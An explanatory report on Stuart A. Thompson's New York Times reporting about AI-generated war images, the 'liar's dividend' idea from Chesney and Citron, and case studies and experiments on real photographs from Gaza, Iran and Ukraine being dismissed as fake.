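# Stuart A. Thompson's reporting on AI-generated images in war and breaking news

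## Thompson's reporting and the idea of the liar's dividend

Stuart A. Thompson reports for The New York Times on false and misleading information online. Since 2023, much of his work has covered AI-generated images and videos and their role when people turn to social media for news of a war or other sudden event. In October 2023, he and his colleague Tiffany Hsu reported that there were few AI fakes of the Israel-Hamas war, but that fear of them led people to dismiss authentic images. Five years earlier, two law professors had predicted this kind of effect. They called it the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes exist.

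### Thompson's beat and methods

Thompson worked in graphics before he covered misinformation. According to Roush's *Thompson to cover disinformation for NY Times tech team*, he was graphics director at The Wall Street Journal, where he belonged to a large team that won a Pulitzer Prize, and then head of visual journalism in the Times's Opinion section before he joined the technology desk. Hsu began covering misinformation with him and Steven Lee Myers in 2022. She was to work closely with both, according to the editors' memo published by Talking Biz News. Her PEN America profile lists deepfake forums and AI detection tools among the things she follows.

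The articles that matter here, with their bylines, are these:

- June 2023: Thompson and Hsu test AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI made an image, in an article that the NZ Herald republished.
- October 2023: Hsu and Thompson, in *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way*, report on authentic war images that people took for fakes.
- 8 December 2025: Myers and Thompson (2025), in *A.I. Videos Have Flooded Social Media. No One Was Ready*, follow the spread of videos made with Sora, an app from OpenAI.
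- February 2026: Thompson, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, returns to the detectors, this time alone on the byline.
- 13 March 2026: Thompson and Cardia (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, identify more than 110 AI-generated images and videos from two weeks of war.

Hsu was also the first author of *OpenAI's Sora Makes Disinformation Extremely Easy and Extremely Real*, which the Times published on 3 October 2025. Thompson and Myers published a longer article about Sora two months later.

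In these pieces, Thompson collects examples, tests tools and asks specialists. He collects examples most systematically in the article with Myers, which The Star in Malaysia republished. Its main example was a TikTok video of a television reporter interviewing a woman about selling food stamps for cash. Neither the woman nor the conversation was real. The Times used AI tools to help classify comments from more than 3,000 users, and found that nearly two-thirds of those users responded to the video as real. That share is striking, but it doesn't establish how many viewers were fooled. Commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, a person can play along with a video without believing it, and the reporters could not tell whether some of the accounts were inauthentic. The reporters also found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the label that YouTube's system should have attached.

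Thompson makes some of the material for his detection tests himself, so he knows the right answer. In February 2026, he had ChatGPT produce a fake photograph of two people laughing. He ran it and other files through more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, over 1,000 scans in all, and then showed the results to the detector companies. Pictures from a war zone don't come with a known answer, so Thompson relies on specialists, who hedge their conclusions. He wrote that several experts thought a gruesome image of a charred body from the first days of the Israel–Hamas war was probably real, but doubts had already spread after some observers dismissed it as AI-generated.

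### Three kinds of misleading picture

People use the term "AI fakes" for many different things, and a single news event can produce several kinds of misleading picture at once. AFP's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* (2026) found both deepfakes and old footage circulating after US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026.

An AI-generated image is one made entirely by a generative model. After the raid, a picture circulated that seemed to show Maduro in American custody. In uncropped copies, PolitiFact found a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal that Google's image tools add to their output. An X user named Weber wrote that he had made the photo with AI and that it had gone "viral worldwide". Many people fell for pictures like this even though they had something to lose by it. Euronews (2026) traced one, of Maduro leaving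 an aircraft, to the official account of the Portuguese party Chega and to a Polish member of the European Parliament, and several online news outlets ran it as real.

An AI-altered image is a real photograph that someone has partly changed with AI. That same month, the White House posted an altered picture of a woman under arrest in Minneapolis. Officials responded to criticism by saying "the memes will continue". In the Associated Press' *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand of Cornell said that calling the picture a meme appeared to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke. This kind of alteration is harder to catch than an invented image because the woman and the arrest are real. Most of the detectors Thompson tried classified the picture as real.

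Recycled footage is real footage from another time or place, or a clip from a video game, that someone presents as showing the current event. It doesn't require AI. AFP found people sharing a video of an "undie run" at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a scene of Venezuelans celebrating Maduro's fall.

Each kind of image needs a different check. Finding the original of recycled footage proves that it was reused, but an AI detector can't help because a camera recorded the scene. An altered photograph can also be compared with its original. A generated image has no original, so the checker depends on a watermark, visual flaws or a confession. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, lists this as one of the technology's military advantages, because propagandists no longer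 have to reuse old pictures and so reveal less about their operations. Faked war photographs are older than AI, and Meier's examples from the First World War include a doctored sky over Australian soldiers at Passchendaele and a British photograph of a captured trench in which the men look suspiciously relaxed.

Asking whether an image is AI-generated is a poor way to tell whether it is true. The undie run was not AI-generated, but it is still a false report about Venezuela. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) also warn in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* against equating AI with fakery, since ordinary editing tools now leave traces of AI in real photographs.

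### Chesney and Citron's argument

The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron. *Deep Fakes* (2018) surveyed the harms that convincing audio and video forgeries might do, nearly all of which come from people believing a fake. Chesney and Citron listed the liar's dividend last, as a different kind of harm, and observed that some of the most dangerous lies are denials.

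Chesney and Citron begin their argument with the technology becoming more accessible. In 2018 the leading method was the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces forgeries and is trained on a second network's assessments of them. Chesney and Citron expected such methods to spread whatever governments did, because the only scarce ingredient was knowledge, which is far harder to control than plutonium. They already had an example in a New York Times reporter who had used a free desktop program, 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, with semi-realistic results.

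The public then learns from journalists and teachers that a video may show something that never happened. If a genuine recording later catches a politician making a disgraceful remark, a flat denial that would once have sounded absurd now sounds possible. *Deep Fakes* argues that this is because "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt" real recordings as well as forged ones.

A recording is strong evidence of an event if it would be very unlikely to exist had the event not happened. When listeners think anyone could have made the recording on a laptop, they find it less convincing and a denial more believable. This effect depends on how easy listeners think faking is, and it can occur even if nobody has faked anything about the event. The shortage of fakes that Hsu and Thompson reported in 2023 is therefore compatible with a large liar's dividend.

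Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". The reviewer at Jotwell thought this was one of the paper's most interesting points, because in computer security, teaching people usually makes them safer, as when they learn to use complex passwords and leave odd attachments alone.

Chesney and Citron also argued that "deep-fake news" would easily catch on as a way to dismiss real reports, because distrust of the press was rising and people already used "fake news" to dismiss inconvenient ones. People also tend to accept what suits them, and the existence of deepfakes gives them a respectable excuse to reject the rest. When the public stops believing what it sees and hears, they argued, power shifts to those whose opinions are most prominent, which favours authoritarians.

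They described a second way for a liar to benefit, by forging evidence that contradicts the accusation. They thought this was risky, since exposure would make matters worse. A case from Gaza suggests a variant that they did not describe. Alimardani and Rigot recount that in April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photograph from Al Shifa Hospital, then spread the result as proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. Exposure was no risk to this forgery because it worked only if viewers noticed the extra leg.

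In 2018, the argument for the liar's dividend was a forecast based on imagined cases and general findings about human bias, without any measurement of whether falsely calling something a deepfake persuades people. It seems weak in two places. The claim that educating the public about deepfakes increases the dividend assumes that warnings make people doubt everything equally. If good teaching makes people better at telling real from fake, the dividend shrinks. People also called inconvenient photographs staged or doctored long before 2018, so a denial that succeeds today might have succeeded even without AI, because of partisanship alone.

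The paper's opening example suggests a further limit. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Chesney and Citron wrote that the damage was limited partly because the genuine image was already circulating widely and partly because journalists paid attention. The same conditions should also blunt a false denial, but they are often missing in a war, when networks are down and witnesses are afraid to film.

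### Three meanings of one phrase

Writers now use "liar's dividend" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Chesney and Citron themselves use "liar's dividend" to mean strategic denial, in which someone harmed by evidence calls it fake. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) cites Tesla's lawyers, who tried to dismiss real recordings as deepfakes. Michigan Public (2025) cites Donald Trump's false claim in August 2024 that a photograph of the crowd greeting Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent, was AI-made. To establish a case of strategic denial, an investigator has to show that the recording is authentic, that the denier stood to lose by it, and that the denier knew it was real. Knowledge is the hardest of these to prove because, without internal messages or proof that the denier was present at the recorded event, a self-serving error looks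 the same as a lie. Meeting all three conditions would still prove only that the denier lied. Proving the dividend requires comparing what an audience believes after the denial with what it would have believed otherwise, which takes an experiment or at least polling before and after.

People who sincerely but mistakenly doubt real images are not lying. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at a food distribution site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation with American and Israeli backing. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the viewers had good grounds to distrust the foundation, and that the deception lay in the framing of real footage. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man raising money online to feed his family in Gaza. Bluesky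 users accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Their reason was sensible, since garbled lettering used to be a common flaw in generated images, but it is also common on cheap blankets.

Doubters are more likely to be sincere if they cite a specific clue, have no stake in the answer, or change their minds when someone produces the original. A good test is whether they also doubt pictures that help their own side. Those who doubt only unwelcome pictures are closer to Chesney and Citron's motivated reasoners, who deceive themselves first.

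Many real cases are hard to classify as either a lie or a mistake. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves, and accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad wrongly called it AI-generated. Those accounts had a political motive for denying it, but they had not bombed the school, and no one has shown what they knew. The charred-body image is similar. Thompson's later account attributes the dismissal to "some observers," without establishing who they were or whether they believed what they wrote. That episode can fairly be called mistaken doubt, but calling it a liar's dividend in the original sense would require evidence about the people who started the doubt.

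A general loss of trust is the broadest meaning and the hardest to pin down. People believe pictures less, even when nobody disputes any particular one. Alimardani and Rigot call this "ambient uncertainty," a term they borrow from shirin anlen of the human rights group WITNESS. A cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* said, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." That is an impression, but researchers could measure this loss of trust. They would need repeated surveys that began before image generators became common, or experiments that test whether people who have just learned about deepfakes trust undisputed, authentic footage less than people who have not.

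They would also have to separate the effect of AI from other causes of distrust. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or inflating the death toll, and some put themselves in real danger by doubting Israeli evacuation warnings. AI-generated emergency alerts added to the distrust. But Alimardani and Rigot attribute it mainly to decades of official lying, which had made Iranians distrustful before they saw any deepfakes.

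## Real images dismissed as fake: case reports and experiments

In October 2023, fact-checkers, like Hsu and Thompson, were seeing few AI fakes of the Israel-Hamas war and real pictures dismissed as fake. Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, reported that month that most of the misleading pictures fact-checkers had debunked were recycled from Syria, Turkey or earlier fighting in Gaza, and that generative AI had not been a major factor. Its first example was a real, graphic war photograph that had been wrongly described as AI-generated in a Community Note, a correction that volunteers can attach to other people's posts on X. The note later disappeared.

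### The photograph of a charred body

The best-documented case is the picture of a charred body that Thompson recalled in 2026. The official Twitter accounts of Israel and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office posted it first, describing it as the corpse of a baby killed by Hamas. According to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, Israel, President Biden and several news outlets had already said that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. Nobody had published evidence for this, and the White House had withdrawn Biden's statement. Some viewers therefore had a reason unrelated to AI to distrust an Israeli government picture of a dead infant.

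DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* names Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israeli influencer, among those who said AI had made the picture. As proof, he attached a screenshot from AI or Not, a free AI detector that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had covered. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told 404 Media that the image showed no signs of AI.

Users of the message board 4chan produced a supposed original, a photograph of a rescue puppy wrapped in a towel, and claimed that propagandists had used AI to replace the puppy with a burnt body. Logically Facts' *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* recounts that Farid's team examined the lines, shading and light in both pictures and concluded that the puppy picture was the generated one. The team's detection software produced the same result. The company behind AI or Not later called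 its result on the burnt body inconclusive because someone had compressed the file and blurred out a name tag.

By 16 October the accusation had lost its main technical support, and Atienza (2023), in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*, rated it false. It still appears in OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents. The entry lists the photograph as a fake confirmed by detection tools, although that result was a false positive. According to the site, such entries are not the organisation's official view.

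Farid's analysis is good evidence that the picture was not AI-generated, but it can't show who the victim was, how old they were or who killed them. The ADL, an American group that tracks antisemitism, reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and the Israel-Hamas war* that its analysts verified images of other victims with similar burns. Those images make the caption more plausible but don't prove it.

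Most people who repeated the claim were probably mistaken doubters, since they had seen a result from a tool that newspapers had written about. Whoever made the puppy picture knew it was fake, so it is closer to the forged counter-evidence that Chesney and Citron described, though on 4chan it may have been a prank. Other doubters didn't use a tool. When an Israeli government spokesperson shared photographs believed to show human remains from Kibbutz Be'eri, including teeth, users on X and Reddit called them "fake AI" and, according to ADL, offered no evidence.

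### Gaza in 2025: a blanket, a sandal and a chatbot

Bluesky users took Saeed Ismail, a young fundraiser, for an AI creation because of his blanket. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* traces the accusation to Rev. Howard Arson, a pseudonymous American account with more than 20,000 followers. Arson had noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" in the weave and guessed that someone had asked a generator for a realistic blanket. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but this didn't settle the matter. Gizmodo confirmed that he was real by checking his Palestinian identity card and talking to him on a video call, during which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. GoFundMe also verified his fundraising campaign. Arson deleted the accusation but said he was still very sceptical.

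Arson had already made this mistake once, when he suspected that a photograph of a Gazan mother, Sahar AlAjrami, was AI-generated because her sandal carried the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI". He corrected himself after finding the same sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before image generators were widely available. He told Gizmodo that people who see many synthetic pictures come to assume that half of everything is synthetic.

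This is the clearest case here of AI causing the doubt, because without image generators the misspelling would have suggested only that the blanket was cheap. Some of the same people might still have suspected Ismail of fraud, since real scammers were posing as Gazans on Bluesky.

A few months later, an X user asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to verify a photograph by Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press that showed a girl in Gaza pleading for food. Grok's answer, which DW reproduced, wrongly identified her as a Yazidi girl near Mount Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found other users repeating this as a reason to reject the newspapers' front pages. They thought the papers had run recycled footage, not that anyone had generated an image. None of the usual meanings of "liar's dividend" quite covers this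 mistake, which came from trusting a chatbot too much.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called the photograph of graves at Minab AI-generated. In India, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party shared it, and Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and online supporter of the ruling BJP, replied that it showed Indonesia during Covid. His post drew more than 600,000 views. In *Mass burial of students in Iran*, Alt News traced the picture to the Iranian foreign minister's post and found that Reuters had carried it on 2 March with a caption placing it in Minab. Alt News then matched another photograph of the burial site to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps.

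The photograph of the graves couldn't be both AI-generated and an old picture from Indonesia, but either claim gave people with a political reason to reject the graves a way to do so. This suggests that politics was a large part of why people rejected the photograph, and that AI was one excuse among several. Still, the AI excuse wasn't absurd, because an AI-generated picture of the Minab burials was also circulating. Siwei Lyu, a forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, identified it for Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. Someone who had seen that fake exposed could honestly have confused it with the real photograph.

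Other accusers offered what looked like forensic analysis. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for a news outlet affiliated with the Iranian state. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of his pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that all the pictures were very likely AI-generated. A forensic heatmap uses colour to mark the parts of an image where software has found irregularities. Specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) said that these heatmaps showed nothing meaningful. One of the specialists, İlke Demir, believed that the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated, citing a legend that read "Low / High / Map".

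Kouchari posted his originals beside the edited versions, predicted that this would convince nobody, and later deleted the post. Stronger evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari did.

The title of the article by anlen and Alimardani refers to weaponisation, which implies intent, but their evidence about the heatmaps doesn't show what the person who posted them believed. Someone could ask a chatbot for a heatmap and believe the result. Honest sceptics also had some reason to distrust Iranian agency pictures. DW reported that AI-manipulated images from an Iranian agency called SalamPix had reached Der Spiegel and the broadcaster RTL through Abaca, the French agency that also distributed Kouchari's work. That is not evidence against Kouchari.

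On 9 March Thompson's own newspaper, the Times, published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared the picture fabricated, citing the even noise across the crowd and the regular spacing of the flags. Its main evidence was an error level analysis, which maps how different parts of an image change when it is compressed again. The thread passed 600,000 views. Conservative commentators, including Mark Levin, spread the accusation, and some accounts claimed instead that the photograph dated from 2020.

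Craig Silverman, a journalist who covers digital deception, found that the institute had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still in the frame. Screenshots add their own compression marks, so the analysis could not show whether the original had been manipulated. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports the newspaper's reply, which named the photographer and the date and made the same criticism of the method. The Times was defending itself, so its reply alone shouldn't settle the question, but Silverman's finding left very little evidence for the accusation. The accusers had an evident interest in discrediting a picture of a crowd cheering Iran's new leader, though it is unknown whether they believed their own analysis.

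In March, Iranian state media falsely claimed that Netanyahu was dead. After he gave a press conference, social media users zoomed in on the recording and found what they took to be an extra finger and missing teeth. Netanyahu responded with a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee and held up both hands with the fingers spread. The Forward's *Is Netanyahu dead?* reports that people then questioned the physics of his coffee cup and, when he posted another video the following day, pointed to a ring that seemed to vanish for a frame.

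If the Iranian outlets knew that Netanyahu was alive, the rumour of his death began as a lie, though inventing a death differs from denying damaging evidence. The users who later studied the coffee cup look more like Chesney and Citron's motivated reasoners, as does the TikTok influencer Guy Christensen, who wrote that the prime minister's death was "too good to be true" and then argued for it anyway. More videos did little to persuade people who had already decided that his videos were fake.

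### Deepfake talk on Twitter during the war in Ukraine

Cases like these show that people do dismiss authentic war pictures as AI-generated, sometimes in large numbers and with harm to the people pictured. How often this happens can't be determined from such cases, because reporters cover false accusations once they have spread, but nobody counts the real photographs that circulated without objection or the accusations that turned out to be right.

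It is even harder to show that AI causes people to dismiss real pictures, because people also reject them without mentioning AI. In the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, some users said that a photograph of a corpse in Tehran came from Syria, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported that critics had accused Iranian war photographers of hiring actors. The fact-checking group Factnameh found no evidence of staging, and one accuser withdrew the accusation.

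In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) present a more systematic collection from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They searched Twitter for posts from January to August 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine, and retrieved 4,869 tweets. After removing bare news links, duplicates and posts in languages they weren't studying, they sorted the remaining 1,231 tweets, in English, German and French, by theme.

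Users labelled real footage as a deepfake in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. In another 85, they doubted footage from the war, in some cases all of it. Many accusations concerned a video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the recording caused the effect, but users took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding and that a digital double had replaced him. Others later made similar claims about Netanyahu.

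The ratio of 60 to 11 shows that, among people already talking about deepfakes, wrong accusations outnumbered right ones in the sample. The tweets date from 2022, when convincing fakes were still hard to make. The ratio doesn't show that false doubt was more common than false belief, because people fooled by a deepfake don't call it one, so the search term left out nearly everyone who was deceived. Twomey and colleagues also couldn't always tell whether a tweet was a joke, or whether its author was working for one of the governments involved.

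The tweets also bear on Chesney and Citron's claim that education feeds the liar's dividend. Ukraine's government had warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. When one appeared that March, people in 36 tweets treated it as expected, which is what a warning should achieve. But when the government published a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment, to make other Europeans imagine the war, people in 15 tweets cited its skill at making such videos as a reason to distrust its other evidence. Twomey and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training made people better at spotting deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9%. Teaching people about deepfakes seems to help them spot fakes while also making them doubt real media, and the balance probably depends on the teaching method.

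### Experiments with false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether people benefit from calling true evidence fake, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant saw a real story about an offensive remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Most read it as text, and fewer than a quarter watched it on video. In the main design, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that the story was false and misleading. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

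Politicians who lied about text reports gained support, even among supporters of the other party. Across four of the studies, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread, so these shifts are modest, though large for a single short statement. In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

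With video, however, neither version of the denial helped in the first study. In a repeat in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty again had no effect. Stressing uncertainty is closer to Chesney and Citron's argument, because it relies on the audience knowing that anyone can forge anything, yet it failed both times against video, the kind of evidence their paper was about.

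This result counts strongly against Schiff and colleagues' prediction that video would resist denial because people think it is harder to fake than text, but the data are old. That belief has since become harder to sustain. OpenAI's Sora did not exist when they collected their data, and people have since become poor judges of still pictures at least. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people took a web test and sorted real photographs from Midjourney images with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, though Pavão had picked difficult examples. Repeating the video experiment today might well produce a different result. The wording may also have mattered, since the politicians in the video condition had to allege a deepfake, while those in the text condition only had to say that the story was untrue.

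The effect on belief was less clear than the effect on support. Three studies found no reliable change in whether participants believed the story. In the last study, Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people may back a politician who fights the press even if they don't believe the denial. Trust in the media did not fall when the politician called the story fake instead of staying silent, which counts against the broadest meaning of the liar's dividend, at least for a single exposure.

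The third study, which had 2,996 participants and used only text stories, produced the result that fits the theory least well. Calling the story misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. But it earned only 0.06 more than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars today may gain no more than liars always have. They also suggest that distrust may have made plain denials more effective, which their design could not test.

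The experiments all concern politicians answering for their own remarks. None involved a still photograph, a war, or a stranger casting doubt on someone else's picture, which is what happened in nearly every case from Gaza and Iran.

When some participants in the second study saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim immediately after reading it, the small gain in support disappeared. Corrections rarely come that quickly in a war. The Times answered its accusers two days after publishing the Tehran photograph, and according to anlen and Alimardani, many Iranians abroad had already concluded that the picture was fake.

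## Counting the fakes, and what platforms did

Early in the Israel-Hamas war, a deepfake of President Biden announcing a military draft drew more than 675,000 views on TikTok. It was badly made and months older than the war. Poynter gave several possible reasons why fact-checkers weren't seeing more deepfakes like it. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, pointed out that people record so much of a war that anyone who wants to mislead has plenty of real footage to choose from. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, thought that AI generators' restrictions on graphic imagery may have slowed people trying to make fakes. The generators also couldn't match the quality of real war footage.

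Caulfield's explanation still holds because the stock of old war footage keeps growing, but the technical explanations no longer hold. By March 2026, almost anyone could make a convincing war scene for little or no money, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

### The case that the fears were overblown

In the same week as Poynter's article, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said demand, much more than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were free and plentiful before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and a small group of very active users consumed most of them. These users could easily find good information but rejected it because they were strong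 partisans or distrusted institutions. Generators can produce more false material, but people's attention is limited, so most of the new material would go unseen.

Better-looking fakes didn't worry them much either, because forgers had been making convincing pictures with Photoshop for decades and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. They argued that generative AI also helps honest journalists. People see far more reliable content than misleading content, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation gained an advantage. As for fakes tailored to each viewer, they thought the hard part was reaching people at all. They listed earlier reporting by Hsu and Thompson among the sources of all three worries, about quantity, quality and personalisation.

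Simon and colleagues also doubted that the liar's dividend depends on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a damaging recording of himself, years before AI image generators were widely available.

Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they said they couldn't rule out larger effects elsewhere. The argument has another weak point for wars and sudden events, because it depends on people already being able to find all the false material they want. In the first hours after a raid or a missile strike, many people want a picture that doesn't exist yet, and they will look at whatever appears.

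### June 2025 and the capture of Maduro

AI fakes were far more visible in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. EDMO describes invented scenes of a ruined central Tel Aviv and downed F-35 jets spreading in Persian, Urdu, Arabic and Western social media. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites a BBC report that three AI-generated videos had drawn more than 100 million views. Israel did attack Tehran's Evin Prison, but forensic analysts later judged that a video of the attack shared by Israel's foreign minister was probably AI-generated.

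The same thing happened with Nicolás Maduro, who was in American custody, where many of the fakes showed him. In *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found that one Spanish-language post of the picture of him beside an aircraft had 2.6 million views. Another image, of Maduro in white pyjamas aboard a military cargo plane, had more than 4.6 million, although the plane had two rows of passenger windows. Elon Musk shared a video of Venezuelans weeping with joy, which had more than 5.6 million views and showed signs of AI generation. Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people had made the custody images because there were no real ones and the gap had to be filled "somehow".

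NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counted seven images and videos of the operation that together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Chopra (2026) reports in *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* that the seven included misrepresented as well as fabricated material, so the count doesn't measure AI fakes alone. People also passed off a photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture in 2003 as one of Maduro with a bag over his head. That picture met the same demand without any AI, which suggests that some of the 14 million views would have gone to something false anyway.

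Chiara Vercellone, a NewsGuard analyst, said that many of the visuals were harder for fact-checkers to expose because they didn't drastically distort the facts. Hagin also saw a danger that someone who has seen Maduro in custody in five different outfits may conclude that even real pictures of his capture are fake.

### More than 110 fakes in two weeks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 13 March, Thompson and Cardia had identified more than 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos about the war. Some showed huge explosions that never happened, ruined streets in places nobody had attacked, and protests by soldiers who don't exist. Others showed Israelis screaming as blasts tore through Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead, and missiles and torpedoes hitting American warships. People viewed them millions of times on X, TikTok, Facebook and similar networks,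 and the reporters assumed there were many more views in private messaging apps, where they can't be counted.

After Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, AI-generated pictures of a burning ship flooded social media. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. The Decoder also repeats the Times's observation that real combat footage is usually shot from a distance and at night, while the fakes looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles.

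Real pictures also became scarcer during the war. Planet Labs, which runs the world's largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, lengthened the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, published a Google Earth picture altered with AI and called it a satellite image of a destroyed American radar station in Qatar. Without fresh satellite images, outsiders had fewer ways to check such claims.

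Most of the war's AI fakes favoured Iran, according to Cyabra, a firm that sells analysis of online influence campaigns. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, thought the aim was to exaggerate Iran's strength and make the war look far more devastating for America's allies than it was. Cyabra profits when clients worry about such campaigns, and it is an Israeli company reporting on Israel's enemy. Sources also describe its headline figure differently. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* credits a coordinated campaign with more than 145 million views across X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Benson and Novoselsky (2026), in *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images*, attribute the same number to tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts, which could include sympathisers acting without central direction.

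Still, the direction of the finding is plausible. The Times's list includes many fakes of burning Israeli cities and damaged American ships, and the weaker side in a war has more reason to invent victories. But a fake that favors Iran need not come from Iran. The Facebook user who posted an AI-generated video of a ruined Haifa in June 2025 was in the Philippines, and the page it appeared on was eligible to earn money from its audience.

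### Was 2026 a real jump?

Five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, wrote that the conflict might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes, according to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes recycled images and video game clips spreading alongside the AI-generated ones. In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, CNN's Daniel Dale says this war differed from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because high-quality fakes made to order, which weren't readily available then, had joined the older kinds.

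These are the impressions of people who watch the feeds all day. An analyst at Brookings, an American think tank, looked for more systematic evidence in X's Community Notes, which are all public, including the many that never appear under a post. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war referred to AI-generated content, a record. Such notes made up 1.5% of the total around the 2024 US election and 7% to 8% in the two months before the analysis.

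Because this figure is a share, a wartime increase in the total number of notes can't by itself explain the rise. Notes about AI had already surged before the war, after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. The war seems to have sped up that rise.

The measure is also imprecise. The search terms included "bot", "chatbot", "Gemini" and "Claude", so the count could include notes that called an account a bot, cited a chatbot as their authority, or said that a picture was *not* AI-generated. The analyst warned that the notes don't prove anyone had used AI, and that some probably dismissed real footage. Part of the increase may therefore come from people growing more suspicious. Still, the rise was fivefold and matched what the fact-checkers saw, so a real jump in AI fakes explains it better than loose search terms alone.

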